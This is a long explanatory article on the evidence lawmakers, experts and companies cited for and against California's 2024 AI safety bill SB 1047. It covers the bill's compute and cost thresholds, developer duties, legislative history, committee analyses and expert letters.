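# The evidence cited for and against California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024

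## What did SB 1047 require, and which facts were in dispute?

Senate Bill 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against those dangers. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and in his veto message he called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science".

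In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are outside groups that propose or promote it. SB 1047 had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) names all three at the top. It is a committee analysis, a report that legislative staff write before a hearing to summarise a bill's effects and the arguments for and against it. It lists "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" in support, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations in opposition. Staff wrote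 eleven more analyses for later committees and floor votes, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a tracking page that reproduces the bill's official history.

### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by running it on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). The bill set its compute threshold, above which legal duties apply, at 10^26 operations. It also defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half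 days, to reach the threshold.

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined a "covered model" as one whose training exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million, as the developer reasonably assessed it using average cloud-computing prices. Inside Global Tech, a technology-law blog, notes that the compute threshold mirrors the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that the cost threshold was meant to exclude models from small companies.

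A model could also become covered through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on additional data. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all of a developer's duties.

The definition moved a good deal before it reached this form:

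| Text | Compute test | Was similar performance enough? | Minimum training cost | Test for fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, on commonly used benchmarks | None | None |
| 16 April 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes, with enough compute to expect the performance of a 10^26 model of 2024 | None | None |
| 3 July 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | No | Above $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
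| Enrolled bill | More than 10^26 operations | No | Above $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing above $10 million |

The March entry is the Judiciary Committee staff's paraphrase. The others follow the California Legislature's April and July texts and the enrolled bill. The clause on similar performance would have extended the bill to cheaper models as training methods improved, but it was no longer in the bill by July.

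From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year to cover the models that "pose significant risk" of critical harm. The agency could not have lowered the cost floor, which would have changed only with inflation. So no regulation under the final bill could have covered a model trained from scratch for less than $100 million, however dangerous the model was.

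### What counted as a critical harm

The whole scheme was built around "critical harm". In the enrolled bill that term covers any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or for which it provides precise instructions;
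- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and causes death, great bodily injury or loss of property through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The text puts no number on "mass casualties" and gives no derivation for the $500 million.

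The bill did not count harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. AI policy researchers call the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow "marginal risk". The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), already limited the term "hazardous capability" to harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Under either version, showing that a chatbot can recite facts from a microbiology textbook would therefore prove nothing unless the model was also shown to get someone further than the textbook does.

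### What developers had to do

Under the enrolled bill, the developer's duties began before training. It had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and build the capability to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for the risk of critical harm, how the testing procedure accounted for later modifications of the model, and when it would order a full shutdown. A senior employee had to be responsible for implementing the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, review the protocol every year, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

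Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

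From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required an independent auditor to check a developer's compliance every year. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Such an incident could be the theft of a model's parameters, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

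The Attorney General could sue over violations, but a court could impose civil penalties on developers for breaking these safety duties only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped these penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the cost threshold. The court could also award damages and issue injunctions.

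The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. It protected employees of covered developers who reported dangers to the state, even if their warnings concerned a model "that is not a covered model". It also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, subject to funding in a later budget.

The standard a developer had to meet changed as the bill was amended. The February version required a developer to determine, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. If it could not, the full set of duties applied until it could. By April this determination was optional and was called a "limited duty exemption". By July the exemption was gone, and every covered developer needed a protocol that gave "reasonable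 assurance" against unreasonable risk. The enrolled bill instead required "reasonable care" and directed courts to consider, among other things, how the developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A developer could show that it took reasonable care without showing that its model was safe, which no test may yet be able to do.

These rules were hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot recall the copies after release. The July definition of a full shutdown included the cessation of "a covered model", without specifying whose copy. The enrolled bill limited shutdown to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, but still required the developer to test for what others might do to the model after release, including fine-tuning it. Read literally, its definition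 of a "covered model derivative" omitted a copy that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, unless they had also combined it with other software. That omission matters because cheap fine-tuning is a common way to remove a model's safeguards.

### From introduction to veto

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 April and approved it 9–0. Two more Senate committees passed it without a dissenting vote, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the lower house, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which produced the bill analysis *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), held the first hearing on 18 June and approved the bill 8–0. The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed it 9–1 on 2 July, and the Appropriations Committee passed it 11–3 on 15 August.

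That last vote came with substantial amendments. Wiener made them in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, and they removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Other concessions made between the July text and the enrolled bill include the move to "reasonable care" and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. But the bill also became stricter on timing, with annual audits starting in 2026 instead of 2028.

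The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August. Some accounts give the vote as 49–15, but the official history reproduced by BillSponsor gives 48–16, citing page 6719 of the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 members who voted yes and counts 16 noes, with 15 members not voting. Bustamante gives the same total. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, after only one senator had voted no in May. The bill reached the governor on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) singled out his concerns about which models it covered.

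### The facts on which the bill depended

The first dispute was whether future AI models could cause mass harm or help someone cause it. If they could not, the testing and shutdown plans in SB 1047 would have added paperwork without preventing any such harm. The bill's text offers very little support for its factual claims. The Legislature declared in its findings that future AI development "may also have the potential" to create novel threats, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, but it cited no study for this. That wording stayed the same from February to September.

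It was an open question whether training compute indicates which models are dangerous. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations made sense only if models above it were generally dangerous enough to be worth regulating and models below it were generally safe enough to leave alone.

The bill sets dollar figures for harm and for training but has no estimate of what the protocols, tests and audits would cost a developer, or of how the rules might affect start-ups and open-weight releases that depend on other companies' models. Supporters could cite the $100 million training threshold as proof that small firms were safe, but the threshold only determines who has to comply. A start-up that builds on another company's covered model still has reason to care whether that model is released.

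Finally, people disagreed about whether the evidence available in 2024 was enough to act on. This is partly a factual question about what the tests, surveys and forecasts of the time had established, and partly a question of how much proof a legislature should require before it regulates to prevent a disaster that has not yet happened.

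## What sources did the committee analyses rely on?

Legislators had staff analyses of SB 1047 when they voted, and these are the closest thing to an official account of the evidence for the bill. Two of them discuss the dangers of AI at length: the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for the hearing on 2 April, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for the hearing on 18 June. They total 74 pages, and neither cites an experiment that tested whether an AI model could help someone cause mass harm.

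A committee analysis has a narrower purpose than a scientific review. It briefs members on a bill and on what staff think needs fixing. Members depend on it because testimony is short. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), the chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each at the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, or about eight minutes of main testimony per bill.

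Staff also had so little time that they could only cite what others had already published. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *2023–2024 Legislative Bill Summaries* gives a total of 650 measures for the two-year session, and the committee's *Agenda* (2024) for 18 June lists five lawyers, or one for every 130 measures. The text of SB 1047 kept changing too. Wiener amended it on 20 March, and BillSponsor dates the Senate Judiciary analysis to 29 March. The Assembly floor analysis of 21 August came two days after one set of amendments and one day before the next.

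The two analyses are strongest when they examine the bill's wording. Senate staff asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used", a phrase in the definition of a covered model. Assembly staff noticed that a developer could escape most of the bill's duties by copying a trained model onto other machines, because the copy would count as a "derivative". They also worried about the clause limiting the bill to harms that would be much more difficult to cause without a covered model. They wrote that the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might use this clause to escape the bill, because he could just as easily have used a knife himself. They also looked up "refrain" in Merriam-Webster to find out whether the bill banned releasing dangerous models or only asked developers to try not to release them.

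The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that SB 1047 required a developer to declare a model safe before training it, but that the developer could not know whether it was safe without training it. Senate Judiciary Committee staff answered that the bill only required a developer to determine whether it could make such a declaration, and to put safeguards in place if it could not. CalChamber (2024) repeated its original reading in a news item the day after the hearing. In June, Assembly staff quoted nearly the same passage from the coalition and wrote that it "explains why this puts developers in an impossible position". The declaration had become an optional exemption by then, which made the argument weaker than in April, but Assembly staff gave it more credit and removed the exemption in their amendments.

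### The Senate footnotes

The first seven of the thirteen footnotes in the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis do not concern catastrophic harm. The first is a drafting note. The next five support a discussion of how to define AI, and cite a Congressional Research Service report, draft rules from California's privacy agency, a federal statute and two documents from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The seventh cites the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on matters such as discrimination and data privacy.

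Footnote 8 cites the 2023 open letter in which Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. In the passage that staff quoted, the signatories wrote that AI systems are becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and asked, among other questions, whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. Footnote 9 cites the one-sentence 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Footnote 10 cites a report by Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Staff quoted its argument that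 regulation will come too late if governments wait for harm.

Staff also relied on two well-known documents without footnoting them. One was a set of 23 principles for AI, produced in January 2017 at a meeting of researchers, lawyers and philosophers in Asilomar, California. Staff reported that 1,200 experts had endorsed the principles and that the Legislature had endorsed them in 2018. They added emphasis to the principle that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". This shows that the concern predated ChatGPT and that the Legislature had already endorsed it, but the 2018 endorsement does not establish whether the concern was correct.

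The second document is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Staff introduced it as highlighting "the serious risks at play", but the passage they quoted only gives categories for AI risks, which can be "high or low-probability, systemic or localized, and high- or low-impact". It doesn't show whether mass casualties are a high- or low-probability risk.

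Several of these sources also came from organisations that were campaigning for the bill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published the Asilomar Principles and the pause letter, and it wrote to the committee in support of SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement, and its advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysis discloses the institute's support and the co-sponsorship, but not where staff cite the documents. Staff took much of their case that AI is dangerous from supporters of the bill. This does not discredit the documents, because they are older than the bill and the scientists and executives whom staff named as signatories had made their careers outside these organisations.

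Two of the last three footnotes cite sources on what AI companies had promised or reported doing, namely a White House fact sheet on voluntary commitments and written testimony to the US Senate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The final footnote cites a Washington Post article, which supplies nearly all of the figures in the analysis. Meta aimed to buy 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022, and universities produced three. Nearly 70 per cent of people with doctorates in AI went into private industry, compared with 21 per cent two decades earlier. These figures are good reasons to consider CalCompute, the public computing cluster in the bill, but they have no bearing on whether a large model could help someone build a weapon.

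### What the Assembly staff reused and what they added

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis has ten footnotes, six of them in text that staff took from the Senate. Under the heading "Risk management", staff reproduced about five pages almost word for word, from the Asilomar Principles through to the think-tank report. They acknowledged this openly and later explained that they did not want to repeat what the Senate committee had covered. They added the missing footnotes for Asilomar, NIST and the policy principles of an advocacy group called TechEquity, but omitted the footnote for the think-tank report and changed the date of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights from 2022 to 2023.

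The two analyses relied on the same evidence. This was not improper, but a member who took them for separate reviews of the danger would have counted that evidence twice.

Assembly staff cited one new source on the dangers of AI. Their analysis opens with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that current and former employees of AI companies had published earlier that month. The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could lead to human extinction. They also wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The employees were well placed to know how their employers treated inconvenient information, so the letter is decent evidence for the bill's whistleblower protections. They warned of extinction but did not demonstrate the risk. Staff nonetheless repeated the letter's wording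 in their conclusion, calling the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of human extinction.

The four new footnotes all concern the technical thresholds. Staff cited "Thoughts on Llama 3", a blog post by the venture fund Factorial Funds, for the claim that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the compute needed for coverage. This claim mattered because staff told members that the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". They cited the European Union's AI Act for its threshold of 10^25 operations. For the amount of text used to train GPT-4, they cited a post on Twitter (now X) titled "GPT-4's details are leaked", which gave a figure of 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. Staff warned that the leaked figures "may not be entirely reliable" but thought they were probably roughly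 right. They compared the 13 trillion with a figure from OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning to question whether the bill's fine-tuning threshold was set at the right level. The footnote for that guide carries the title of a product announcement.

A blog post and a leak are weak evidence for a law, though staff deserve credit for flagging the leak. They had few better sources because OpenAI had not published these details about GPT-4.

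The table lists the sources in both analyses. Its last column records whether staff took a measurement from each source. A source may contain measurements that staff did not use.

| Source | Kind | Used by | Claim that staff or the quoted party supported with it | Measurement taken from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service report, draft state privacy rules, federal statute, two OECD documents | Official reports and legal texts | Senate | How a law should define AI | None |
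| Asilomar Principles | Statement of principles | Both | Experts and the Legislature had recognised catastrophic risk | None |
| NIST risk framework | Official framework | Both | AI's risks are serious and unusually hard to manage | None |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Official principles | Both | The public needs protection from unsafe systems | None |
| TechEquity's principles | Advocacy group's principles | Both | Developers should carry the burden of proof | None |
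| Pause letter | Open letter | Both | Unchecked AI progress may pose existential risks | None |
| Extinction-risk statement | Open letter | Both | Leading scientists and executives fear extinction | None |
| Center for a New American Security report | Think-tank report | Both | Regulation should come before harm | None |
| President Biden's executive order | Official order | Senate | The bill's threshold had a federal precedent | None |
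| White House voluntary commitments | Company promises in an official fact sheet | Senate | Developers had accepted similar duties | None |
| Altman's Senate testimony | Testimony | Senate | Companies already test models before release | Length of GPT-4's testing, but no result |
| Hinton's and Bengio's statements on the bill | Endorsements | Senate | The threats are real | None |
| METR's statement | Testers' judgement, quoted in a sponsor's letter | Senate | The next models might be dangerous | None |
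| Washington Post article | News report | Senate | Universities lack computing power | Counts of chips, models and careers |
| "A Right to Warn" | Open letter | Assembly | Companies avoid oversight of serious risks | None |
| Factorial Funds post | Investor's blog | Assembly | Leading models used a tenth of the threshold | An estimate of compute |
| EU AI Act | Law | Both | A definition of AI; a precedent for a compute threshold | None |
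| "GPT-4's details are leaked" | Leaked post | Assembly | GPT-4 learned from 13 trillion tokens | An unverified figure |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning guide | Company document | Assembly | A little fine-tuning can change a model | A rule of thumb: 50 to 100 examples |

In the passages that staff quoted, the trade associations opposing the bill referred to the executive order and to NIST's unfinished work on testing standards. In those passages, they cited no study for their claims about lost innovation or for their claim that small models could be riskier than large ones.

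### "No basis in reality"

The sharpest disagreement about danger in either document is between the Chamber of Progress and Senate Judiciary Committee staff. The trade group wrote that SB 1047 would force developers into "speculative fiction" about machines run amok and other nightmare scenarios "for which there is no basis in reality". The staff replied that this contradicted the "very clear public proclamations" of industry leaders and leading academics. They repeated the extinction statement, then quoted Hinton and Bengio on the bill without a footnote for either.

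The reply refutes the Chamber of Progress's objection if the Chamber meant that no serious person believed in these dangers. Two of the most eminent scientists in the field believed in them, and the heads of the companies building the technology had signed their names to the same view. Executives' warnings about their own products deserve some weight, even if investors also learn from them how powerful the products are.

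But the more natural reading is that no facts supported the scenarios, and the reply does not adequately address that. Staff reported what distinguished people believed but not why they believed it. Hinton said that forty years earlier nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. That is a reason to distrust any confident forecast about AI, whether of disaster or, like the Chamber of Progress's, that nothing terrible would happen. Bengio wrote that AI systems "beyond a certain level of capability" can pose meaningful risks, but he did not say where that level lay, which lawmakers needed to know to set a numerical threshold. The extinction statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, and it concerns an outcome far worse than $500 million of damage, the minimum for some of the bill's critical harms.

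Expert opinion is still evidence, and legislators rely on it whenever they cannot check something themselves. Hinton and Bengio were far better placed than a trade group to judge where AI research was heading. But their expertise was in how AI systems learn, and the harms in the bill also depend on facts about weapons and critical infrastructure. Judging whether a chatbot would help a terrorist make a pathogen, for example, also requires a biologist's expertise.

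Staff quoted no study, expert or example from the Chamber of Progress's letter to support the phrase "no basis in reality", a sweeping claim about models that nobody had yet built. Its allies in the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce evidently disagreed. They complained that the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models", though they did not say what those risks were.

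The Senate Judiciary Committee analysis contained a better reply elsewhere. Staff quoted Wiener as explaining that the models in question would be larger than any yet trained, and that without testing nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in them. Wiener was conceding that no one had demonstrated the danger and defending the bill as a way of finding out. In *SB 53*, a later analysis of a successor bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma".

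Wiener's argument also has limits. Nobody can rule out hidden dangers in any untested technology, so a legislature needs some reason to single out this one. The warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the executives are a reasonable basis for investigating AI, but they do much less to justify the bill's heavier provisions, such as penalties of up to 30 per cent of a model's development cost. Those provisions make sense only if the danger is likely enough to be worth the burden.

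### Company promises as evidence that the duties were workable

Opponents also said that developers could not comply with the bill. The Chamber of Progress called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable". Senate Judiciary Committee staff answered this objection by quoting the companies themselves, and had more evidence to cite on this point than on danger.

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for risks including biosecurity and cybersecurity. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model parameters from theft, and let outsiders find and report flaws. Staff concluded that "the very companies that would be regulated by this bill" had committed to similar safeguards.

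Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that it was "vital" for companies working on the most powerful models to test them internally and externally before release and to publish the results. He wrote that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and that outside experts had probed it for false information, hateful content, disinformation and information related to the proliferation of weapons.

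OpenAI's chief executive described testing a model before release with help from outsiders. This is fair evidence that a large developer can do such testing, and it would be hard for OpenAI to call it impossible. The Center for AI Safety gave some support from outside the company when it mentioned in its letter that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had done early safety testing for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

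The bill required more than testing, though. Under the March text, a developer could avoid the full set of duties only by reasonably ruling out hazardous capabilities and certifying this under penalty of perjury. The commitments that staff quoted all fell far short of this, because the companies promised to look for dangers but not to prove there were none. The commitments also didn't mention a shutdown capability or a duty to withhold a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Altman described a process but didn't say what result would have kept GPT-4 off the market. GPT-4 was also too small for the bill to cover, so his account could not show that the same methods would work on a model trained with ten times the compute.

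Committee staff conceded that most developers would probably be unable to declare a model safe before training it, and that the language on developers' obligations was "arguably overly vague". They wanted "concrete benchmarks and standards", and Wiener promised to keep working on the text. The trade associations argued that, because such standards were missing, California should wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its own.

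By June, committee staff had reached a firmer conclusion but no longer cited evidence for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis states that the bill's requirements "are not onerous", partly because they match procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Staff gave no footnote for this and did not discuss the White House commitments or Altman's testimony in their own analysis. "Claim" was a careful choice of word, because a promise shows that a company considers a duty bearable, or at least wants to appear to, but not that it carries the duty out. "A Right to Warn", written by AI company employees, expressed doubt that companies would do so without outside pressure. If that doubt was justified, the voluntary commitments strengthened the case for the bill in two ways, since companies could do the work and might stop when it became expensive.

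### References to tests of dangerous capabilities

Three passages in the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis refer to tests of what models could do, but none includes a result. In the first, Wiener wrote that testing by developers and independent auditors suggested that current models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might. He named no test, auditor or warning sign, at least in the passage that staff quoted. The second is METR's statement that it was "no longer obvious" that models more capable than GPT-4 and Claude would be unable to cause catastrophic harm, which members saw quoted in a co-sponsor's letter. The third is Altman's remark about weapons information. He wrote that OpenAI had reduced the risks its testers found, but did not say how much help GPT-4 had given them.

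The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection came closest to making a judgement of their own. They asked whether GPT-4 could cause a critical harm and answered "Possible, but unlikely", without citing a source. A few lines later they allowed that models above the bill's threshold "may end up being completely harmless". Both statements were reasonable given that nobody knew the answer, and they were more candid than most of what either side told the committee. They also show that the committee lacked evidence that the models it wanted to regulate were dangerous.

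The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff wrote with more certainty in July. Gillmore (2024), in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate*, quotes their view that powerful AI tools can make it easier for malicious people to carry out "sophisticated attacks with potentially devastating consequences". They argued that this danger and the unpredictability of advanced models showed an "urgent need" for oversight. In the quoted passages, they name no test, incident or source to support the claim of danger. Staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee addressed the easier question of what the bill would cost the state, which they estimated at up to $10 million a year.

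## What did expert letters, surveys and opinion polls establish?

Committee staff had quoted eminent people's beliefs about AI without giving their reasons. Between July and September 2024, many such people wrote to state officials or newspapers, where they could explain their reasons directly. Most wrote while Wiener was still amending SB 1047, so some of their complaints concern clauses that had changed by the time the bill reached the governor.

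### The scientists and employees who supported the bill

On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and the leaders of both houses in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that SB 1047 was "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Their co-signatories were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. All four feared that people would misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop weapons, and that AI agents acting without human direction would add to the danger. They conceded that the nature and timing of these risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary. They saw "a real possibility" that some would emerge "within years, rather than decades".

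They cited no study, test or incident to support this. They relied on their standing as experts, employees' accounts of "reckless" development at some companies, and a comparison with Boeing, where they blamed lax regulation for horrific results. The Boeing example is a reason to doubt that companies will regulate themselves, but it has no bearing on whether AI can cause a catastrophe.

The professors also left the size of the risk open. Someone could have signed the letter whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 5 per cent or 50 per cent. The professors' only prediction with a deadline was that weakening the bill would look like an even clearer mistake "within a year", once companies had released more capable systems. They did not say what those systems would be able to do, so it is hard to think of anything that could have proved them wrong by August 2025.

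One of the professors' arguments was bad. Some investors had dismissed the bill's scenarios as science fiction, and the professors replied that, in that case, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This would follow if the bill had only punished companies after a catastrophe, but it also required protocols, tests and audits from every covered developer. A company that thought the danger imaginary would still have had to pay for them.

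A week later, Bengio (2024) wrote in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that people were using an open-source model "at a massive scale to generate child pornography" and that its developer could not take it back. He named neither the model nor a source. The example illustrates well why a mistaken open release is hard to undo. But such images were not among the bill's listed critical harms, and supporters themselves said that SB 1047 applied only to models larger than any in existence, so the bill would not have covered the model he described.

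On 9 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that they believed the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. They also wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* repeats the San Francisco Standard's count of 37 signatories who worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

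Those 37 people publicly contradicted their employers, which is a good reason to think they meant what they said. Their jobs also gave them some insight into what a developer can test, so their statement is stronger evidence about feasibility than about danger. On danger, they wrote "may soon" and gave no date or finding. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) was just as conditional, warning on 23 August that AI companies "may create systems that pose a risk of critical harms".

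The bill's sponsors addressed the timing of the danger in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, their answers to common questions. They described the harmful capabilities as ones that "models currently do not possess", but thought it "possible" that models trained in the next couple of years would have them.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected SB 1047 to apply to it. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with major amendments. It wrote that AI systems at the time were "in most cases not yet capable" of catastrophic harm, but that the trend suggested "a strong likelihood that they will be in the near future". In support, it cited 2023 testimony to the US Senate by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

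After Wiener adopted many of the amendments, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a second letter, dated 21 August and signed by Amodei. He now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was "not certain of this". He also gave the most specific forecast in any of these letters, writing that Anthropic's work with experts in biodefence and cybersecurity showed a trend towards the potential for serious misuse, "perhaps in as little as 1-3 years".

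Those years run from August 2025 to August 2027, so the period was still open in October 2026. Amodei was forecasting what people could do with AI systems, so the right check is capability tests on models released since 2024, and a lack of reported attacks would not refute the forecast. The forecast is hard to refute in any case, because "perhaps in as little as" marks only the earliest plausible date. If there were no sign of dangerous capability by September 2027, Anthropic could still say that progress had been slower than it might have been.

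Newsom also had no way to check the forecast. Amodei reported a trend in his letter, but did not say which tasks Anthropic had tested, how well people did on them with and without Claude, or how many models the trend covered. He was asking the governor to trust a company's reading of its own results. Still, Anthropic had run tests, so its forecast had better support than one based on general impressions of the field.

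Anthropic had better evidence on whether developers could comply. It had a policy similar to the safety protocol in SB 1047 and had applied it to two major product launches. It found the policy effective and "a reasonable burden" for any company able to train a covered model. It also said that the first launch had "uncovered many ambiguities", even though its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy. This first-hand experience helps both sides, because it shows that a large developer could write and follow such a protocol and that a state agency trying to dictate the contents in 2024 would probably have got some of them wrong.

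In July, Anthropic proposed that the state should mostly punish failures after a catastrophe. Under that scheme, it wrote, an honest sceptic could choose not to guard against risks he did not believe in, but he would risk punishment if a catastrophe followed. The professors' reply to the investors did not work for Wiener's bill, though it would have worked for Anthropic's version.

### Li, Ng and LeCun

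Opponents relied most on an article by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, published on 6 August, Li (2024) predicted that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, "shackle open-source development" and sound a "death knell" for academic AI. She cited no study to support these predictions and no case in which a similar rule had had such effects.

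She wrote almost nothing about catastrophic risk. She complained that the bill failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", but the potential harms she named were bias and deepfakes, which Wiener had not written it to solve. She did not deny that AI could help someone build a weapon. Her article described the bill's drawbacks but gave legislators no evidence about whether the danger was real.

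Li objected mainly to the "kill switch", the required ability to shut a model down, arguing that developers would hesitate to build on an open model if its maker could delete it. Representative Zoe Lofgren made the same argument a day later in a letter to Wiener. Replying to Lofgren on 11 August, Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, called this inaccurate and wrote that "the bill is clear" that a developer had to be able to shut down only a model in its own possession. But the July text, which was current at the time, did not specify whose copies a full shutdown covered. Li and Lofgren read the wording in the most alarming way, but they had found a real flaw, which the enrolled bill fixed.

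Li's other arguments were weaker. She wrote that the bill regulated models that used a certain amount of computing power "or" cost $100 million, but a newly trained model had to meet both tests. She also wrote that developers could not predict every possible use of a model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, answered in *Dear Fei-Fei* that they did not have to, because the bill asked for "reasonable safeguards" against a short list of extreme harms. Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, so her "death knell" claim depended on large companies ceasing to release open models. That is a prediction about business decisions, which expertise in computer vision does little to support.

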